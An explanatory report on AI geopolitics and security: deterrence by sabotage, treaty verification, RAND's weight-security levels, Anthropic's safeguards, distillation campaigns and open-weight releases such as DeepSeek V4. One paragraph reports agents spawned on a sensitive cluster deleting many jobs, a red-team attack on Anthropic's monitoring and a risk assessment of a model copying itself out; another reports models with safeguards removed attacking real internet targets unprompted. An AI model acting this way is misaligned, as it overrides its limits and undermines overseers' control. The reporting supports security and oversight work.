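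Even according to these replies, MAIM would be much safer with inspections that nobody has yet agreed to, and governments might have to keep frontier AI physically concentrated on purpose. The UAE, however, is reportedly considering breaking up its planned AI campus because a single site is too exposed.

Governments would also have to decide how much progress is too much. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI advances in small steps, none as obvious as a missile launch. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as the red line. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. Even a slower recursion might be hard to recognize, because developers already use AI for most of their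 coding and could take people out of the remaining work one task at a time.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. This is rather weak evidence, because other countries have had many other reasons to leave the grid alone.

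Even a clear threat deters only if the other side believes it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to cyberattacks. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might count on that. Abecassis, and separately Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organization, raise another problem. A country that gives in to the threat loses its AI program, which is about what sabotage would cost it. Racing therefore pays if

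(1 − p) × V > p × C

where p is the chance that sabotage stops the project, V is what the country gains by finishing, and C is whatever sabotage costs it beyond the program itself. Giving in counts as zero. If C is close to zero, racing pays unless sabotage is certain to succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if the race continues. A country that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research, and may avoid the methods most likely to provoke its rivals. If it continues anyway, its rivals can increase the pressure. Hendrycks and Khoja want to raise C in the formula. One obvious way to do that is to threaten things other than AI, but this would also make a wider war more likely.

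They also expect attitudes to change. Governments now regard training a model as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous, but mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The United States hasn't yet said how it would respond to an attack on its own AI industry. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage a significant gap, and recommends credible commitments to specific responses such as sanctions.

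The worst outcome would be war. Rehman and colleagues warn that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early, and they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja, however, see a bid for total dominance as the aggression and sabotaging it as self-defense. They also argue that agreed steps would let a government signal its alarm with a small action before doing anything drastic.

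In September 2025 they compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. The comparison has become less reassuring since Iran answered the 2026 bombing by attacking other countries in the region. Unlike Iran, the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and they have other disputes that an AI crisis could worsen. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

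### How long a loss of compute would delay AI

Most of this debate concerns whether a government would dare to act. A quantitative model published in 2026 asks how much time a loss of compute would actually buy. The author first sets the amount of "effective compute" a country would need to reach a given level of AI, such as superintelligence:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

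The delay is how much later a country reaches the target after losing part of its compute. The baseline combines an existing forecast of growth in the world's AI compute with a forecast of software progress. Estimates of the United States' and China's shares of that compute rely on Epoch AI's data, and China's share falls from about 14% to 9%. Software efficiency doubles when better algorithms halve the arithmetic needed for a given result. Software progress also depends on compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

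The resulting delays are roughly one to five years, even for very large losses, and at most three years if the loss comes in the last year before superintelligence. The author concludes that a government could postpone a rival's superintelligence this way but not prevent it, and that relying on such attacks to maintain a stalemate indefinitely would be extremely risky. The longer delays would also involve damaging dozens of sites, which no government could pass off as a limited action.

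Losing existing data centers would cause a relatively short delay, because the country is forecast to add more compute each year than the year before. Losing chip production early on would cause a much longer delay, since most of the chips the country will need don't exist yet. Near the end of the forecast, losing production would make little difference because the country would already have most of those chips. Losing chip production would therefore cause the longest delay when governments had the least evidence that superintelligence was coming.

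A government could also make up for much of the loss by pooling the compute that survived. Much of a country's AI compute normally goes to companies other than the leading developer or to serving customers. In one version of the simulation, the government gives nine tenths of the surviving compute to the leading developer, which uses all of it for research. This nearly offsets the combined loss of data centers and chip production. After some smaller losses, the leading developer ends up with more compute than it would have had without them.

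These results depend heavily on how fast compute grows. If it grows 3.3-fold a year, the average rate since 2022, today's entire stock would make up only 30% of the total a year from now. If growth fell to 1.5-fold, today's stock would make up 67%, and losing it would be far more serious. Growth already seems to be slowing, and factories are running near capacity, so a country couldn't just order replacements faster. Both suggest the delay could be longer than in the simulation.

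Software progress is harder to judge. The simulation assumes that AI increasingly speeds up AI research, so a country with fewer chips can still catch up quickly through better algorithms. If progress depends more on large experiments, losing most of its chips would also greatly slow a country's software progress, and the delay would be longer. OpenAI's heavy use of compute for experiments is consistent with this, though nobody outside the company knows how many of those experiments were necessary.

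The simulation's most doubtful assumption seems to be that the damaged country would pay whatever it takes to keep to its original building schedule. The author admits that private investors would probably pull back. OpenAI's lease in Abu Dhabi apparently stalled after drones hit ordinary cloud data centers nearby. A government that believed its survival was at stake might pay for the construction itself, but it would have to find the money during a crisis that could also be wrecking its economy.

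A delay won by force might still be of little use. The author expects a country attacked in this way to disperse its AI work into hardened sites under military or intelligence control, and to concentrate on abilities that would protect it from another attack. That dispersal would make later sabotage and inspection harder. Hendrycks and Khoja need the standoff to last only some years, until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify. One to five years might be enough, if countries that had just attacked each other were able to negotiate.

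### What a treaty would have to check

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a detailed treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and believe that superintelligence built with current methods could plausibly lead to human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

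The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by the two countries alone would gain perhaps a couple of years.

The draft has limits on both training and hardware:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
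|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping more than 16 H100e together | Only in a monitored facility |

These limits are strict. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the upper training limit allows, and even DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. The hardware limit roughly matches the training limit, since 16 H100s running nonstop at their rated speed would need a year to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft targets new capabilities, so people could keep using existing AI models.

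To enforce such a treaty, its members would have to know where the chips are. Officials could register new chips as they left the factory, which is practical because only a handful of factories make them. Chips already in use would be harder to trace. To find them, intelligence and law enforcement agencies would combine supply chain records, mandatory reports, power consumption data, whistleblower tips and inspections of suspicious sites.

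Satellites would be useful mainly for monitoring the largest data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one of several ways to verify future AI agreements. Its case studies of sites in Ajman and Memphis found that company announcements didn't always match what was on the ground. But satellite images don't show the chips inside a building, and the study deals mostly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller data centers may be in existing buildings in the middle of a city.

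A cluster at the draft's limit of 16 H100e, or two ordinary servers, is far too small for a satellite to pick out. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China through 2025 would fill about 41,000 clusters of that size. A hidden site with a thousand H100e, less than a thousandth of what Colossus 2 has, could pass the upper training limit in about six days at the chips' rated speed. Training a model well beyond today's frontier would take vastly more compute, so the treaty could probably still work with some chips missing, as long as nobody could combine many small clusters into one large training run.

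Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing, because the same hardware can serve customers or train a new model. Scher and colleagues would give them continuing physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant ways for the chips to report their own use. They acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a site's code and report only whether it complied, which would keep company and military secrets from human inspectors. They describe the idea as speculative.

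Algorithms can keep improving even when chips are counted, so training runs within the limits could produce better models every year. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations. Research would be much harder to check than a gigawatt campus, because a few researchers can work on a new idea without a substation or cooling towers, and a government that wanted to cheat could bring them into its own secret programs.

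Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and so continue itself. Scher and colleagues seem to share some of this concern. Their draft allows for sanctions against countries that stay outside the rules and, if necessary, for disrupting their AI development. Governments would still threaten sabotage, but they would do so to enforce a published limit instead of acting on their own guesses about a rival's progress.

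Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. The agreement would give up the American lead and some of AI's benefits, and could create some risk of authoritarian abuse. In November 2025 they thought the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that waiting would make it harder to enforce, as hardware spread and the supply chain became less concentrated. The world's stock of AI compute has probably more than tripled since.

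## Theft of model weights and how labs guard against it

The developers and cloud companies that hold a model's weights have to protect them from theft, because counting chips, as the MIRI draft treaty proposes, would not stop someone from copying an existing model. If the weights are stolen, a closed model can end up on machines that its developer can't switch off and that no government knows about.

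### RAND's five levels

The common scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) wrote to give companies and governments shared terms for discussing the problem. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and most of the others came from government, the security industry or independent AI research.

The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skills, then listed ways to reach a model's weights. They included a method if it had a documented real-world case, if most of the experts thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts knew of cases that had never become public. The experts also helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company.

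The final list has 38 methods of attack, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through an employee. Eight of the methods are probably feasible only for states and attackers of similar ability, so a company used to dealing with criminals may never have prepared for them.

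The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker. A system at a given level should usually stop attackers of that class and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Skilled individuals, capable groups with other priorities |
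| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that matter most to such a state |

RAND estimates that the most capable countries can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop. SL5 is meant to protect the few targets that such a country wants most. A government that thought a rival's AI threatened its survival, as the argument for MAIM assumes, would presumably count the rival's weights among those targets.

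In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible". Developers would have to keep weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. They would need eight independent layers of defense, compared with two for SL3, and probably help from national security agencies. Selling a model to the public makes this harder, because customers expect to reach it over the internet at any hour. A model used only by the developer's staff would be easier to isolate. Anthropic has at least one such model, called Model 2, and has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

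The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no defense could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. The upper levels are a compromise between these views, so a company that met the SL4 requirements might be much safer or less safe than the label implies.

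### Limits on data and on people

A thief who breaks into a network still has to get the weights out of it, and their size makes this slow. The minimum time is

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave the network

Copying a terabyte of model weights (8 × 10¹² bits) would take a little over two hours over a link that carries a gigabit per second. If the developer limited outbound traffic to ten megabits per second, copying would take more than nine days, and the developer would have that long to notice. At a given limit, a larger model would take longer to copy. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outbound traffic in 2025, among more than 100 security measures.

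RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and need not hinder legitimate work much, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. Part of the difficulty must be that developers have good reasons to move weights. Anthropic can't serve Claude from three continents without sending copies of the weights to each, so somebody has to be able to make exceptions.

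Limits on who may touch the weights are mainly a defense against insiders, whom the experts generally agreed were a significant risk. If each of n people with access has a chance p of being willing to steal the weights, then

chance that at least one is willing = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person with access independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that at least one would accept is 63% with 1,000 people and 2% with 20. Nobody knows the real probability, which would depend on who was offering the bribe. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

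One way around the disagreement is to let people work with a model without being able to copy it. Most jobs don't require direct access to the weights, so software can run the tests or adjustments a researcher requests without handing the weights over. Anthropic's page on its Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) lists plans from October 2024 for such tools. The company also planned to grant only temporary access to the weights, for a stated reason and with a colleague's approval, and to plant fake weights that would reveal an intruder. By 2025, access to the weights required authorization from two people, so a bribed employee would need an accomplice or a colleague who approves requests without much scrutiny.

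The experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was a promising next step. It uses special hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it, which could help protect copies of the weights on machines the developer doesn't own. In mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production use.

### How secure the labs say they are

Developers don't say publicly which of RAND's security levels they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk from the research organization FAR.AI. Anthropic does say which attackers it aims to stop, and that aim is close to SL3. The critical essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the list from the company's policy, which includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods.

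Anthropic narrowed this commitment in May 2025. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still excludes sophisticated insiders, as well as states that use novel attacks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' defenses, and it has an interest in seeming no worse than they are. But its judgment is consistent with RAND's conclusion about SL5 two years earlier. According to Learn Anthropic, an unofficial summary, Anthropic cited that conclusion when it rewrote its policy in February 2026 and suggested that a company might be unable to meet the higher standards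 alone.

The August report lists ten notable controls on the weights, including the limits on outgoing data and the two-person rule. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and did not say which six. Withholding the caveats may be sensible, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but without them outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work.

The critical essay's main objection is that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams must cover teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the cloud companies whose machines run Claude. An Anthropic employee replied that, in their impression, the company was highly protected against people at its partners who can physically reach the machines but aren't authorized to access the weights. The critic took Anthropic's position to be that the partners' executives count as sophisticated insiders, whom the policy doesn't promise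 to withstand. If so, part of Claude's security depends on trusting the leaders of companies that also compete with Anthropic.

Copies in other countries raise a similar problem. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret, but it warns that protecting them will be much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services are willing to use state power at home. The same presumably applies to an American developer's copies on machines in such a country, where the government could send officials to the site.

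Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to secure. According to rud.is, the company wrote in a report that each new compute supplier gives attackers more to attack, and that some suppliers have weaker security than others. Anthropic also expects AI to improve attackers' abilities faster than companies can improve their defenses. The chip shortage adds to the risk from new suppliers because it pushes developers to rent compute wherever they can.

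An incident and a test have both exposed gaps in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use. In the incident, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others, and Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no records to check. Separately, a staff member of METR, an AI evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. An insider could also exploit unmonitored access, though neither case involved stolen weights. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview also assesses whether a model might copy itself out of the company's systems.

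### Known leaks and the lack of known thefts

As of 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and possibly two, whose weights had permanently leaked. A Meta language model leaked online in March 2023. In January 2024, the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Both companies have published the weights of many other models, so these leaks are weak evidence of how well companies that keep their best models closed protect them.

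As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. Other incidents can look like weight theft in a headline but involve trade secrets, which can be very valuable but aren't a working model. In 2024, for example, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

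In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. rud.is reports that they could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had reached the weights. Cutting off the key was enough because the model had never left Anthropic's control. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from running the model.

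The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. The owner may not notice a theft, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place. A state that had stolen a model would want to keep the theft secret, and the victim might too. RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of its national security experts said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

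Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen a leading model, and that 80% of such thefts would stay secret. The absence of public reports should lower that estimate only to about 17%. It is much better evidence that no leading closed model has leaked onto the open internet, since thousands of people would have downloaded the weights.

### What stolen weights are worth

A thief would need chips and the model's design to run a stolen model. RAND considers the design harder to protect than the weights because it is much smaller and more employees have to know it. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

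A thief who took the weights would escape the safeguards around a commercial model. Anthropic's Fable 5, which it sells widely, and Mythos 5, which only invited organizations can use, have identical weights, according to rud.is. Fable adds filters that block dangerous requests. Anyone who stole the weights from a data center that serves Fable would therefore have Mythos, so limiting who may use Mythos does little to limit where its weights are stored.

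An evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute gives some idea of what models' normal safeguards prevent. The institute removed them from several models, gave the models internet access and ran one hacking challenge 122 times. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet without being told to. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. A criminal group with one copy of such a model and a modest number of chips could do serious damage, so the number of copies is a poor measure of the risk.

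A state that wanted to compete with American developers would get less from the theft. It would lack the chips to serve the model to hundreds of millions of people and the team already working on the next version. If Chinese developers are still about six months behind, as the MIRI researchers estimated in 2025, stolen weights would save them roughly that much time, and the advantage would shrink with each new American release. The theft could be worth more if the stolen model sped up the thief's research, much as American developers now use their models to write code.

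### Know-how

To keep up without stealing again, the thief would need to know how the developer builds its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to RAND's 2024 study, examines how companies could protect this knowledge. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Such insights have halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

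A company can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight such as a training method may exist in code, design documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Insights are also small, so a limit on outgoing data that delays a terabyte for nine days wouldn't stop someone from passing one on in conversation. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one of the most valuable ideas in the field, and participants in the study thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call.

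Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts and identified 44 ways insights could leak, six more than RAND's earlier list for weights. The experts rated the human routes highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Employees who reveal too much at a conference or party are a major risk, and may not realize they have done anything wrong.

The study sets out five security levels for insights, parallel to those for weights. Their central principle is compartmentalization, meaning each person learns only what their work requires, so few people know a whole method. The lower levels mostly involve basic good practice, which many frontier developers may already follow. The two highest levels could involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and ordinary communication. Researchers make progress partly by talking to each other, so a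 company that adopted these measures might protect its lead but also slow its own research.

A stolen insight can improve every model a thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that obtained the method before it was published would not have gained a new model, but could have made each of its own models far more useful.

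A rival that stole a lab's training methods would still need data, engineers and enough chips to train a model. Physical concentration therefore protects better against the theft of methods than against the theft of weights. A small group can do harm with a copy of Claude, but without a very large cluster it could make little direct use of the methods for training Claude's successor. It could, however, sell them to someone who has such a cluster.

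### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, lets a developer learn from a rival's model without breaking into the rival's systems. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American companies object when competitors distill theirs.

According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic both said in early 2026 that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had distilled their models on a large scale. Lawfare noted that Google had reported similar attempts on Gemini, one involving 100,000 queries. In April a White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns that used tens of thousands of accounts.

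The US government made its most specific accusation on September 8, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused the six of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the advisory said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Two days later, a threat report from Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese labs accused of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

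The Chinese embassy called the April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The accusers are the Chinese companies' competitors and a government that has long accused China of stealing technology. Much of their evidence is in usage records that outsiders can't examine and that can be hard to interpret. Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, compared separating distillation from legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", Michigan Public (2026) reported. A commentator quoted by ASIS, a security industry association, said such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

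Still, three American developers reported the same pattern, and Microsoft's researchers had seen signs of it in 2024, when people allegedly linked to DeepSeek took large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. Chinese companies have probably distilled American models on a large scale, but it is less clear how much this contributed to their progress. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, thinks it partly explains their rapid gains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models.

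The quantities in the advisory suggest that the answers would supplement other training. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens of answers would be far too few to build one from scratch. They could be much more useful for refining a model that a company had already trained, especially if they showed how to work through difficult problems.

Anthropic counts a distillation attack on its models as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model gets measurably better at high-risk tasks such as coding, hacking or biology. The campaign of 100,000 queries that Google reported was ten times that size. To make transcripts less useful, Anthropic replaces some of a model's visible reasoning with shorter summaries. In its tests, other models trained on such transcripts improved clearly less in coding and hacking, with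 mixed results in biology. According to rud.is, the full set of defenses covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic described those defenses as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate evasion.

Distillation is a partial substitute for theft. The copying company gets a model that resembles the original on the kinds of questions it asked but may be much weaker elsewhere. The company needs chips, engineers and a good model of its own to start from, and it has to repeat the work whenever the original improves. The original's owner can also cut off its access. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in the April memo that distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting the practice. But nobody can undo the training of a finished copy, which would keep running even if every American data center shut down.

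The White House promised to share information about distillation with developers and help them coordinate, a response that Lawfare called underwhelming. But Anthropic's August report, as rud.is summarizes it, warns that stricter checks on customers and better defenses against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. Companies that can no longer learn enough from Claude's answers would have the most to gain from stealing its weights, and some of them may have help from a state that Anthropic does not expect to keep out.

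## DeepSeek V4 and the release of open weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without stealing them. On April 24, 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models for anyone to download. Chinese developers have since published several stronger models. If such releases continue, they will limit how long any AI capability stays only on machines that a few companies control.

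### V4 at release

V4 comes in two sizes, both mixtures of experts. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them on any one token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, gave the file sizes as 865 gigabytes for Pro and 160 for Flash, and thought V4-Pro was the largest open-weight model yet. DeepSeek published both under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and resell the models.

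DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per active weight per token, the training run took

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform that much computation in under six days at its rated speed, and probably in a few weeks in practice. The figure excludes experiments and later refinement.

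DeepSeek's own report puts V4-Pro about three to six months behind the best closed models. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, put the gap at about eight months. CAISI treats models like students who all sit the same exam, and fits the equation

chance that a model solves a task = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On its published scale, 200 extra points of ability triple the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were about 12 times as high. The American model closest to V4-Pro was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

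The two estimates differ mainly because they use different tests. V4-Pro got 96 or 97% on three mathematics contests, about as good as any American model. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, it got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. Developers can tune a model for public tests, or train it on the answers by accident, but they can't easily do either with a private one. CAISI also chose its tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure it had set the model up properly. These checks make CAISI's estimate more convincing than DeepSeek's, even though CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China.

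### Which chips trained V4

*DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released V4 with "full support" from Huawei's chips. *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (The Next Web, 2026) cites reports that the company tuned the model with Huawei and Cambricon before release and, reversing the usual practice, gave Nvidia and AMD no early access. V4 still runs well on American chips. DeepSeek tested one of its main speed improvements on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, and published the Nvidia version of the code.

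It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used for training. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) notes that Reuters reported some training on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that Huawei never specified which stage. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, takes most of the computation and keeps thousands of chips in constant communication. Much of the later refinement consists of running the model many times and scoring its answers, which suits weaker chips better.

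According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that the company had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham calculates that the Huawei chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's customer traffic and much of the refinement, but finds no proof that they were used for pre-training. He thinks DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important runs, which is consistent with its earlier failure to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips.

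Chinese chips can probably train a model of this size, whichever chips trained V4 itself. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it used more than 50,000 domestic chips to train LongCat 2.0, which also has 1.6 trillion parameters. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 10²⁵ FLOP, almost the same as V4-Pro, and finds Meituan's claim technically feasible. But Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run took or how often it failed, and LongCat performs much worse than the leading models.

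### Later open models

Other open models overtook V4 within about two months. In June, the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) judged it to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

Moonshot followed in July with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It ranked third overall on tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that by October 20 the top open model on the same ranking was MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*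 (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world by parameter count.

DeepSeek has also updated V4. The August version of V4-Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters and takes up 893 gigabytes, according to Willison's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026). In October the company released V4.1-Flash, a mid-sized model with 552 billion parameters, also under the MIT license.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

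A developer can call off an open-weight release until the weights are public. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. Between those dates, American and British government testers examined the model's hacking skills, which they describe in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If they had found something alarming, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. DeepSeek published V4's weights on the day it announced the model, so outsiders had no chance to test it first.

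Everyone who downloads the weights has a complete model that runs without contacting the developer. CAISI tested V4-Pro on rented Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek could not have stopped it. In June, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because its customers never had the weights. An order to withdraw V4 would have to reach every person and company that has a copy, and nobody has a list of them.

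Deleting V4's original download page would do little to restrict access to the model. The page is on Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open models, so an American court could probably have it removed. But copies would remain on private drives and company servers, and anyone with a copy could post the model again. China also has hosting platforms, such as AtomGit, that are beyond the reach of American courts.

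The published download counts cover whole groups of models. China's industry ministry says that Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Xinhua gave the same figure in July, so the current total is probably higher. Automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, so 10 billion downloads doesn't mean 10 billion copies, and most of the files are presumably much smaller than V4. Still, a recall would fail even if only a few thousand people had kept the weights.

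Modified versions make a recall even harder, because anyone can train an open model further and publish the result under a new name. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. SEA-LION v4, a Singaporean model popular in Southeast Asia, is built on Qwen.

Governments are already having trouble deciding what counts as a particular developer's model. In October the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert point out that it is unclear whether the order also covers modified versions and models trained on DeepSeek's output. Nvidia has long relied on DeepSeek's models to train its own Nemotron models.

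### How far open models trail closed ones

The newest estimates come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), CAISI, and Epoch AI (2026, and the summaries on its *Open-weight models* page).

| Source and date | Open model tested | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day since January | General | 4 |
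| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Several | Furniture assembly from photos | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI's general estimate combines many tests into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, the researchers took the best open model then available and calculated

lag = that day − the last day when the best closed model was not significantly better

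They then averaged the results. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test data. An open model counted as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Under this generous rule, the average lag is four months. It would be six months if the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's.

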